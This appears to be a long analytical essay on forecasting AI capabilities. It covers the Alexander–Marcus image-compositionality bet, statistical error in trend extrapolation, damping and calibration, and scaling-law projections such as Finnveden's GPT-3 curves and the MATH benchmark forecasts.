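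To check the pattern, Alexander gave a recent version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He then scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. From this he projected that "in a year or two" OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", that could solve all of these problems.

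Alexander tested only examples that the older model got wrong, so his check could not show whether anything had become worse. Marcus credits this observation to his collaborator Ernest Davis in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply from the same month. In the full set of questions, Davis found some new mistakes and more modest gains. The five image prompts have the same bias, since DALL-E 2 had failed all of them. A forecaster who tested only DALL-E 1's failures would have missed the decline in spelling between the first two generations.

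Alexander's projection has three parts, and they deserve separate grades.

The date was right. DALL-E 3 came out sixteen months after the post.

The forecast was mostly wrong about the method. OpenAI did scale up the model, but DALL-E 3's synthetic captions and new text encoder are hard to describe as "basically no different". Alexander's earlier guess about a better language model was closer, though the improvement took much longer than a few months.

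His projection of the result was also wrong, if the five prompts fairly represent the problems he meant. He had projected that DALL-E 3 would solve all of the problems, and it solved two of the five prompts.

Alexander won the bet even though most of the projection behind it failed. The terms didn't specify a method and allowed a model from any developer. GPT-4o, which met the terms, had a different design from DALL-E 2, so its success is weak evidence for the post's subtitle, "AI Size Solves Flubs". If the terms had required a model named DALL-E, Surge's scores suggest he would have lost, because DALL-E 3 was the last model with that name.

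After the Imagen test, Alexander claimed some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough to improve compositionality. It's hard to say what would count against this, because although scaling is fairly specific, almost any new method could be called normal progress once it has worked.

### Whether five prompts can show compositionality

Marcus accepts that Alexander won but objects to the conclusion people drew from the win. In his June 2022 reply, he had already argued that the important question was whether a general kind of failure persisted, and that fixing the particular examples he and Davis had published wouldn't answer it.

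After the premature claim for Imagen, Marcus (2022) complained on statistical grounds, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, that Alexander had used five questions of his own, allowed ten attempts at each, tried several models and celebrated the best result. He compared this to flipping a coin five times, where five heads in a row will turn up about once in 32 trials. He preferred Winoground, a benchmark with 1,600 items by his count. In it, a model must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as plants around a lightbulb and a lightbulb around plants. People scored about 90%, while none of the models its creators tested did much better than chance.

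The coin comparison is a little unfair, because a coin lands heads half the time, while a program that ignored word order would rarely put a top hat on a cat in a factory. Also, Winoground tests whether a model can match captions to pictures, not whether it can draw them. But Marcus is right that five prompts measure a success rate very imprecisely. A model that drew only 55% of such scenes correctly would still get all five right about 5% of the time. Alexander agreed that Marcus made some sensible points about how sure to be after five examples, but he stood by his claim of "some evidence".

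The dispute resumed in 2025, partly because Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", when the written terms were far narrower. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus called this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for a bolder one. He added that the prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o on them, deliberately or by accident, which is called data contamination.

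Marcus also tried new prompts. He asked GPT-4o to line up five figures on a stage in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor holding a bicycle that had no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

Alexander replied that his original post had already dealt with everything except contamination, and that GPT-4o handled other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own tests give Alexander some support, since Marcus reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a new scene about as complicated as the ones in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

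Alexander had also published an example that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under one arm and reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. Most of these details came from the public prompts, so the picture should have been fairly easy if contamination were the main reason for GPT-4o's success. GPT-4o seems to have had more trouble with the number of details than with their novelty, although a handful of attempts is too few to establish that.

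Alexander suggested that the model was like a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and that it might improve by drawing part of a picture and then rereading the prompt. He admitted he couldn't prove this. Marcus takes the same sort of failure as a sign that the model has no general ability to build a scene from its parts. A test that could separate these explanations would have to increase the number of details step by step and record the model's success rate at each step, which neither of them did.

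Marcus ended by forecasting that failures like these will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. The forecast has a date, but he didn't define "easy" or name a judge. It also has the opposite bias from Alexander's bet, for which Alexander fixed his prompts years in advance and needed a few successes. Marcus can choose his prompts after seeing the model and needs a few failures. Both men could therefore be right about a model that draws 95% of difficult scenes correctly.

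### A checklist for wording a projection

Most of the trouble with the bet came from details that a few more sentences could have settled. Anyone projecting a model series should write these down before seeing the next model, along with a probability:

- The system. Name the model, or say how to pick it and who picks. Say whether it must be on public sale, because Google had announced Imagen before the bet began and Alexander still needed three months to get anyone to run his prompts on it.
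- The task. Describe the kind of prompt and how many details each one has. Keep the actual prompts secret until the test, or have someone write them afterwards, and include some that the current model already gets right.
- The threshold. Give the share of prompts the model must pass and what counts as a pass. If colour or style matters, say how red a basketball has to be, or at least who decides.
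- The number of attempts. Use one image per prompt to measure reliability. If the forecast allows more, report how many succeeded as well as whether any did.
- The date. Say whether the model must pass on that day or at any time before it.
- The judge. Choose somebody with no stake in the result, and have them describe each picture before they read the prompt. Both sides should approve any change to the terms.
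- Other developers' models. Decide whether a rival's success counts, and whether a successor under a new name does.

With these details, Alexander's looser projection might have become: "By 30 June 2024, OpenAI will sell access to a model called DALL-E 3 with at least five times as many parameters as DALL-E 2 and the same basic design. Gwern will then write 100 new prompts with four details each, and the model's first image will be correct for at least 80. No other model counts. I put the probability at 60%." The numbers are illustrative. The parameter count would be the hardest part to judge, since OpenAI might not publish it, so the forecast should also include a rule for that case. The simplest rule is to score the result and the date separately and leave the method unscored.

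## How much one or a few leaps can show

Even a well-worded forecast needs a number. The forecaster has to estimate it from the few generations released so far, so they could misjudge both the shape of the curve and its steepness.

### Four curves through the same two scores

Suppose one generation scores 20% on a benchmark and the next scores 40%. The forecast for the three generations after that depends on what the forecaster assumes will repeat:

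| What repeats | One generation later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score gains 20 points | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| The score doubles | 80% | 160% | 320% |
| The log-odds rise by 0.98 | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Errors fall by a quarter | 55% | 66% | 75% |

The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 40% means odds of about 0.67, which is 2.67 times as high. Multiplying the odds by 2.67 in every generation adds 0.98 to their natural logarithm. The score then follows an S-curve, rising fastest in the middle of the scale and slowing as it nears 100%, which it never reaches. In the last row, the error rate fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, and is projected to fall by a quarter again in each later generation.

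Doubling fails because it gives a score of 160%, which is impossible, and adding equal points fails one generation after the table ends, when it gives 120%. The other two rules never give an impossible score, but their results for the third generation differ by 18 points. Under one, the model is wrong 25% of the time, and under the other, 7%. That difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model, because the higher rate means more than three times as many mistakes.

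A third score may not show which pattern the series follows. If the next generation scores 62% on a test of 500 questions, sampling error is about 4 points either way, so the result fits both equal gains in points and equal gains in log-odds. The forecaster needs a reason other than the scores to choose between them. If most questions are of middling difficulty, a steadily improving model should follow something like the log-odds curve. If each generation fixed a quarter of the previous one's errors, errors would fall by a constant proportion, but it's hard to know that in advance. People who project the performance of GPT models from their size face a similar choice between straight lines and S-curves.

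A forecast on a measure with no maximum can't give an impossibly high score, but the forecaster still has to choose a curve. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on software tasks and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fits an exponential curve to these time horizons, which grows by the same factor every year.

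Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from METR's data. Its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. As they point out, the two errors aren't directly comparable, because METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon and they fitted the time horizon itself. The S-curve also has an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either curve.

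Results from later models support the exponential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduce METR's chart up to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, and it still shows an exponential rise eleven months after the supposed inflection point. The trend could still be an S-curve that bends later, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential well before its bend.

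Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that increases by the same multiple can require different amounts of improvement. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who took the earlier increase as a standard leap would tend to expect the later one too soon.

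### How far the rate can be off

Now suppose the forecaster has picked the right curve, and let y be the score on a scale where that curve is a straight line, such as log-odds. A simple model of progress is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average leap and nₜ is a random shock with mean zero and variance σ². The shocks are independent of each other. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its shocks accumulate, so if one generation turns out unusually good, the next starts from that higher level.

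The forecaster has seen m leaps and wants to predict h generations ahead. The error builds up as follows:

1. They estimate μ by averaging the m observed leaps. An average of m independent shocks has variance σ²/m, so this is the variance of the estimated rate.
2. They add the estimated rate h times. This multiplies any mistake in the rate by h and its variance by h², which gives h²σ²/m.
3. Meanwhile h new shocks arrive that nobody could have predicted. Their variances add up to hσ².
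4. The new shocks are independent of the old ones, so the two variances add.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore

σ²(h + h²/m)

and its square root is the typical error. For three generations ahead, a forecaster who has seen one leap gets σ²(3 + 9) = 12σ², or a typical error of about 3.5σ. With four leaps it falls to 2.3σ and with ten to 2.0σ. It can never fall below 1.7σ, because the three future shocks remain even if the forecaster knows the rate exactly. As a rule of thumb, when h is greater than m, the mistake in the rate contributes more to the error than the future shocks do. Anyone who projects three generations from a single leap is well into that territory.

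Consecutive leaps add up to the distance from the first generation to the last, so the estimated average leap depends only on those two endpoints. Extra models in between add little information about the rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, fits an exponential to the time horizons of ten GPT models, released between February 2019 and November 2025, and extends it to the end of 2030. Five of the ten are versions of GPT-4, so the fit draws on fewer than ten generations of evidence.

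The formula gives errors in units of σ, and a single leap can't show how big σ is. To estimate σ², a statistician squares each leap's distance from the average leap, adds up the squares and divides by m − 1. With one leap, the average is the leap itself, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. A series that gains exactly 20 points every time and one that gains anything from 0 to 40 can both start with a gain of 20.

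Two leaps give only a very poor estimate of σ. If σ is known and the shocks follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.64 typical errors either side of the forecast. When the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same leaps, that multiplier rises to 6.3 with two leaps, 2.4 with four and 1.8 with ten. The forecaster can instead borrow σ from other technologies, but this requires some evidence that they behave similarly.

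### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on the costs of real products. They collected data on 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The rates of decline varied widely: for example, about 40% a year for transistors and about 2% for American milk.

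They then ran a backtest, fitting their method to data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what followed. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the logarithm of the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they mainly used the 6,391 that looked at most 20 years ahead.

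The errors grew with the horizon much as h + h²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what the formula gave because the shocks weren't independent. A year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at almost every horizon. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds because they chose 0.63 to produce it. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25. With 0.63 in their extended formula, the typical error three steps ahead rises from 2.3σ to 2.8σ for four observed steps and from 2.0σ to 2.5σ for ten.

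Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved with more history, up to 16 years, the longest window they reported, which is a reason to keep a series' early generations in the calculation unless something specific makes them irrelevant. Some of the trends broke, and the measured errors include those breaks. But the choice of technologies made the method look slightly more accurate than it was. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive, and a forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which ones to leave out.

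Their most useful finding for AI may be that technologies that improved faster also had bigger shocks. On their fitted line, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks is about 0.76 times the yearly improvement, plus a small constant. If AI generations behaved similarly and came out two years apart, σ would be about half of an average leap, because some of the yearly shocks would cancel out. This estimate is rough because it applies a finding about costs to test scores, but a forecaster can use it after a single leap.

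In the benchmark example, half of a leap is about 0.5 in log-odds. The table shows what that implies for the 93% forecast, assuming the log-odds curve is right, the shocks are independent and the observed leaps averaged 0.98.

| Leaps observed | Typical error three generations ahead | 90% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5σ | 42% to 99.5% |
| 4 | 2.3σ | 66% to 99% |
| 10 | 2.0σ | 71% to 98% |
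| Enough to know the rate exactly | 1.7σ | 75% to 98% |

After one leap, the projected range runs from almost no further progress to a nearly perfect score. Long records also leave a lot of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes for solar modules, which had become about 10% cheaper per year. They still gave a 5% chance that the modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Basing forecasts on something other than time may not improve them much. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time, and finds that in the vast majority of cases the two were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

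### Why the next leap is likely to be smaller

The formula assumes that the forecaster chose the series without considering the size of its last leap. But people usually start projecting a model series because that leap impressed them.

Suppose that a series' leaps average 1 unit with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that people make projections only after leaps of at least 1.5. About one leap in six is that big, and those leaps average 1.76. The next leap still averages 1. Someone who projects three more leaps like the last one expects a gain of 5.3 units, when the average outcome is 3. Progress hasn't slowed, and the projection is too high only because an unusually large leap prompted it.

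A forecaster can correct for this by moving the estimate part of the way towards the average leap of comparable series:

estimated rate = average + w × (observed leap − average), with w = s²/(s² + σ²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rates across series. If rates vary across series about as much as leaps vary within one series, w is one half, and an observed leap of 1.76 becomes an estimated rate of 1.38. Choosing comparable series is the hard part, because someone who compares DALL-E only with other famous successes will correct too little.

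Historical collections of breakthroughs have the same problem. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* and found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. But the group mostly investigated cases that already looked likely to contain jumps, so its count can't be used to estimate how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

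A big leap can still be a reason to expect more, because it may come from a better method, which can make later improvements easier to find. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, a jump is commonly the start of a change in the growth rate. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was a jump in the height of the tallest structure, and further pyramids soon raised the record again. A forecaster who expected more after Djoser would have been right for a while, but after the tallest pyramid nobody built anything higher for nearly 4,000 years.

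Improvements can also multiply. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have trained language models to reason through a problem before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the underlying model's capabilities. They prove that if several technologies each follow an S-curve and start one after another, their product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In their fit, the underlying models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. But the argument holds only while new methods keep arriving, and the size of the last leap is not evidence that another will follow.

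We can roughly quantify the reply using Farmer and Lafond's persistent shocks. With their parameter at 0.63, a step 1 unit above average is followed, on average, by a step 0.45 above average, and the effect then disappears. In the example, the leap after 1.76 would average 1.34 instead of 1, and the three leaps together would total about 3.3 units, which is more than 3 but still well below 5.3.

### Letting the trend fade

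Business forecasters have a standard way to be cautious about trends, called damping. A damped forecast adds a little less at each step. If T is the latest estimate of the trend and φ is a number between 0 and 1, the forecast for h steps ahead is

current level + T × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

With φ = 0.8, three steps add 1.95 leaps instead of 3, and the total added never exceeds 4 leaps, however many steps are projected. In the benchmark example, adding 1.95 leaps instead of 3 lowers the forecast from 93% to about 82%.

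Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 series from the first of the M-competitions, which are forecasting contests. The data covered company and industry sales, economic statistics and population. They hid the end of each series, then forecast it with one model that had a straight trend and another that could damp the trend. The average error one step ahead was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without it. Twelve steps ahead, it was 16.7% with damping and 19.9% without it. Damping reduced the median error over all horizons only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding very large misses.

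Damping has done well since then. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the third competition, using software to set φ. The fitted trends had some damping for 84% or 70% of all the series, and 71% or 57% of the annual ones, depending on how they set the starting values. They also cite a review that calls the damped trend a benchmark for other methods to beat.

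It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AI. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie looked separately at a sample of yearly series, most of which had strong trends. The software damped only about 20% of these, and its forecasts were about as accurate as those from a straight trend. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data whenever the trend was strong. AI time horizons look more like the strongly trending series than like erratic monthly sales. Gardner and McKenzie also damped straight-line trends in the original units and excluded exponential growth as "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. A forecaster who had applied that exclusion to METR's chart would have been badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond used logarithms and left their trends undamped. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, although progress was somewhat slower than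 forecast at longer horizons.

Damping makes most sense when the evidence for a trend is weakest, as with a single leap. The forecaster then has to choose the damping parameter φ by judgment, because one leap can't show whether a trend fades. For a trend with years of measurements on a logarithmic scale, it's more reasonable to keep the central forecast close to the trend and include the damped version as a low scenario.

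### How wide people make their intervals

Competition organizers eventually began to judge ranges as well as single numbers. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest that tested 61 methods on 100,000 time series and also evaluated prediction intervals. A 90% interval is well calibrated if about 90% of outcomes fall inside it over many forecasts.

People forecasting AI tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In late 2024 the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, with 90% intervals wherever the answer was a number (Carlini 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*). One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. A range of 0 to 100 was certain to be right, but readers gave ranges so narrow and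 scattered that no possible answer falls inside more than half of them.

Carlini could therefore tell before 2027 that these readers were overconfident, because at least half of their 90% intervals for that question will miss whatever happens. He found overconfidence on every question, both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought it would never be useful. His readers chose to take part, so they may not represent forecasters in general, though they probably know more about AI than most people.

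A forecaster can easily make the same mistake with a model series. After seeing one leap from 20% to 40%, they might forecast a score of 93% three generations later, with a range of 85% to 97%. Under the assumptions in the table above, that range has about a 38% chance of containing the score, even though it looks cautious.

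## Projecting by model size and training compute

A model series may have only three or four generations, but developers often train several sizes of the same generation. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper reports scores for eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. A forecaster can plot those scores against model size, amount of training data or training compute to estimate what a larger model would score. Unlike version numbers, these are measurable quantities that a developer chooses and pays for.

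### Finnveden's projection from eight sizes of GPT-3

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) extrapolated performance on the 11 categories of benchmark in the GPT-3 paper, which include translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He used few-shot scores, where the model sees some solved examples in its prompt before the question.

He first put the scores on one scale. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options and nothing on a translation test, so he calculated

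normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

If the maximum is 100%, a score of 70% on the four-option test becomes 60%. Setting the maximum took some guesswork. Where he had a human score, he assumed a maximum about 5% higher, and for translation he says he picked 55% somewhat arbitrarily.

He then averaged the categories with equal weight. OpenAI had averaged over individual benchmarks, and its curve turned sharply upwards for the largest models. Ten of those benchmarks tested arithmetic, where performance had improved suddenly, while the average category had only about 4.5 benchmarks. Weighting the categories equally made the upturn much gentler.

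OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that was far more than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models therefore did unusually well for their size, so a line fitted to the eight models' performance against size would understate the benefit of making a model larger.

Instead, Finnveden used loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. This approach assumes that two models with equal loss will do equally well on the benchmarks, whether they reached it through size or data.

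He fitted the scores against the logarithm of the loss, once with straight lines and once with S-curves running from 0% to 100%. He expected the straight lines to overestimate scores above 90%. He used the S-curves as his central estimate, though he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high because the data still looked fairly straight.

The last step turns loss back into something a developer can buy. An earlier scaling law from OpenAI gives the number of parameters N and tokens D needed for a given loss. If the model sees each token once, training takes about

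C = 6ND

operations. Under this law, a model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times as much data, and therefore about 55 times as much compute.

On these curves, near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought such scores would become more likely than not at 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, or $100 billion to $1 trillion. He expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. He thought a model that good could automate work such as customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most human work.

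### How later models compared with the curves

PaLM, Google's April 2022 model, had 540 billion parameters, was trained on 780 billion tokens, and took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Google didn't report a loss, so Finnveden inferred one from the model's size and data. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he found that its average score was right on the trend he had fitted to GPT-3. PaLM scored above trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, on trend in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and below trend in question answering, text completion and working out what a pronoun refers to.

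He still found the result slightly disappointing. Two years had passed since GPT-3, and Google claimed to have improved its methods, so PaLM should have beaten a curve that assumed no such improvement. He also warned against relying much on the average, since he had weighted the benchmarks arbitrarily.

In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, whose developers hadn't published their size or training compute. He used a leak to CNBC to estimate PaLM-2's equivalent compute at between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's average score fell between the curves' predictions for those two figures, and was close to both. This is consistent with the curves, but the compute range is so wide that the score would have fit even if the curves had been moderately wrong.

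For GPT-4, he used a training compute estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he used. GPT-4 was above the curve on grade-school science questions, on it for everyday common sense, and below it on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading comprehension with arithmetic. The average was again on trend, but four nearly saturated benchmarks are weak evidence for any curve.

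A reader objected that S-curves don't extrapolate AI performance accurately, and recommended a curve made of several power laws joined together. Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to extend a line from only the last few points. He granted that how fast models rise above chance might not be strong evidence of how fast they approach the maximum score. If so, scores from the bottom half of the scale don't reliably predict when a benchmark will saturate.

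### How a new scaling law moved the projection

The conversion from loss to compute turned out to be the less stable part. CSET's *Scaling AI Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Google improved performance with Chinchilla, a model of only 70 billion parameters, by training it on more data. The team behind Chinchilla also fitted a new scaling law:

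reducible loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Reducible loss is the part of a model's loss that more parameters or data can remove. For PaLM, the formula gives 0.04 from limited size and 0.19 from limited data, so Google trained PaLM on too little data for its size. With the same compute, a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens would have had about 17% lower reducible loss. Training compute alone therefore doesn't determine a model's loss, and size alone predicts it even less well.

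Finnveden first redrew his graph with the new law without adding any new scores. The compute needed for an average score of 90% fell from about 10²⁸ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁶, or from about $42 billion to $2 billion at his 2020 prices. If the compute used to train leading models grew fourfold a year, this change would bring the forecast date forward by more than two years. The projection became more optimistic because developers could use the new law to get more from the same compute.

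### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

A developer has better information than an outsider, because it can train small models with the recipe it plans to use for the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. For the first, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to smaller models, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. None of these models used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

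For the second, OpenAI predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 100%.

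A small model may never solve a hard problem, which gives it a success rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

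These forecasts are impressive across three and four orders of magnitude, but they cover problems that small models could already solve sometimes. People usually want forecasts for the problems OpenAI had to leave out. OpenAI also published the forecasts only after they had largely succeeded, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it tried others that failed.

The GPT-4 Technical Report says that some capabilities remain hard to predict and gives Hindsight Neglect as an example. In this task, a model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $20, and then wins. The bet was still bad, because on average he would lose $88. The solved examples in the prompt have correct answers, but they can mislead the model into judging bets by how they turned out.

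According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models generally start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10²² FLOP. One explanation for such declines is that larger models choose a tempting wrong answer more consistently. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, whereas extending the curve would have predicted that it would do badly.

### Three forecasts for MATH

A projection by model size can be far off, as one for the MATH benchmark was. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark, which has 12,500 problems from high school competitions. GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters solved 5.4% of the test problems, and a version with 1.5 billion solved 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues projected that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, the score of a PhD student who didn't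 especially like mathematics.

Anyone can rebuild that number from the two scores:

1. Making the model 15 times larger added 1.5 points, which is about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase.
2. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points.
3. At 1.28 points each, that is about 26 more tenfold increases.
4. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, 26 tenfold increases give about 10³⁵.

The arithmetic is right, but it extrapolates across 26 orders of magnitude from evidence that spans only one. With 5,000 test questions, sampling error alone could change the 1.5-point gain by about 0.9 points either way, so the projection would range from 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁹ parameters.

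The paper also contained evidence that data could matter more than size. The team had trained the GPT-2 models on extra mathematics exercises, and the smallest scored 5.4%, slightly more than a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that hadn't seen the exercises. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would be impractical and that large improvements would need new algorithms. That was a sensible reading of their result, but it didn't indicate how soon new methods might arrive.

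In August 2021 the research group of Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks. Professional forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in every year from 2022 to 2025. They could allow for new methods as well as larger models.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
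|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely for 2022.

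Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast. Hypermind's software sometimes limited how wide a range people could enter, but Samotsvety had no such limit. The 2022 result was still around the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026, so the software and Hypermind's low average payout of about $20 per question probably don't fully explain the forecasting error.

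The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which was announced on the day the forecasts fell due and described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The team further trained three sizes of PaLM on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The model generated many worked solutions to each problem, and the team took the most common final answer.

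| Parameters | PaLM | After training on mathematics | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The first column shows the effect of size alone. PaLM gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, the method behind the 10³⁵ estimate would have given between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ parameters for a score of 40%, but Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion.

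The 2021 projection held three things fixed that Google then changed. The first was the training data. The additional training raised the largest model's score by almost 25 points and took only about 3% as much compute as training PaLM. The second was whether the model wrote out its working. In 2021 this had lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%, because mistakes in early steps spoiled later ones, but Minerva relied on it. The third was the number of attempts per problem. Having the largest model solve each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points to its score. These extra attempts use no training compute, so a graph of score against training compute doesn't include the compute they need.

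Forecasters did better after they had been surprised. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following year. According to Planned Obsolescence, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He expected about the right amount of progress both times, but two results aren't enough to show that his method was sound.

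### The best score for a given amount of compute

If training methods keep changing, a forecaster can ask what the best available methods achieve with a given amount of compute, and how quickly that answer goes out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing model evaluations and some 2,400 new ones. The models had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into something like a usable assistant.

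For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should fall below:

boundary = y₀ + L/(1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the boundary is 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

To see how long a boundary stays accurate, the team divided models with downloadable weights into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and checked it on the next. On the four benchmarks that cover specialist knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the other two, which cover mathematics and following instructions, too many new models exceeded the boundary, especially in mathematics.

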